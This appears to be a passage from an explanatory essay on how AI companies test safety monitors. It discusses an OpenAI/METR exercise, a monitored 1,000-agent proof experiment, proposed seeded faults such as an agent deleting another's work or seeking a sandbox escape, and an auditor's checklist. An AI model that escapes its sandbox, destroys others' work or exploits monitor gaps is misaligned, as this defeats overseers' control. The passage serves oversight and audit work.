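The exercise also found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it has fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked. The public account is short, and OpenAI could redact anything it considered confidential, though METR endorses every published finding. The exercise didn't produce a miss rate, so readers can know roughly how much of OpenAI's traffic the monitor covered that summer, but not how well it judged that traffic.

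### A thousand agents under watch

The largest of these examples is an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed every action afterwards. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access and could reach the shared code and database only through a gateway.

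Checking every file edit would close the kind of gap exposed by the stress test of Claude Code. The setting also made monitoring easier. The agents had few ways to escape, and ordinary software checked the proof, so a false proof would have failed even if the agents found it convincing.

The agents might have behaved just as well without monitors, so the finished proof isn't evidence that the monitors work. Deliberately introducing faults would be a better test. For example, testers could instruct one of the thousand agents to delete another's work, or to look for a way out of its sandbox, and measure how long the monitors took to notice.

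### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor who has to judge whether a company's monitoring is adequate should ask for:

- the list of harmful actions, with proof that the company wrote it before the tests
- the number of seeded faults and misses for each type of harm, and how many of the faults were repeats or variations of one case
- the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, for the same version and threshold
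- the share of actions that reached a monitor, and every kind of action that skips it
- results for the whole system, including the human reviewers, with the monitor on and off
- records of what happened when the company disabled each component
- the versions and dates of the models in the tests, next to those now in use
- who ran the tests, who paid for them and who could veto publication
- the individual verdicts, and permission to seed a few faults that the company doesn't know about
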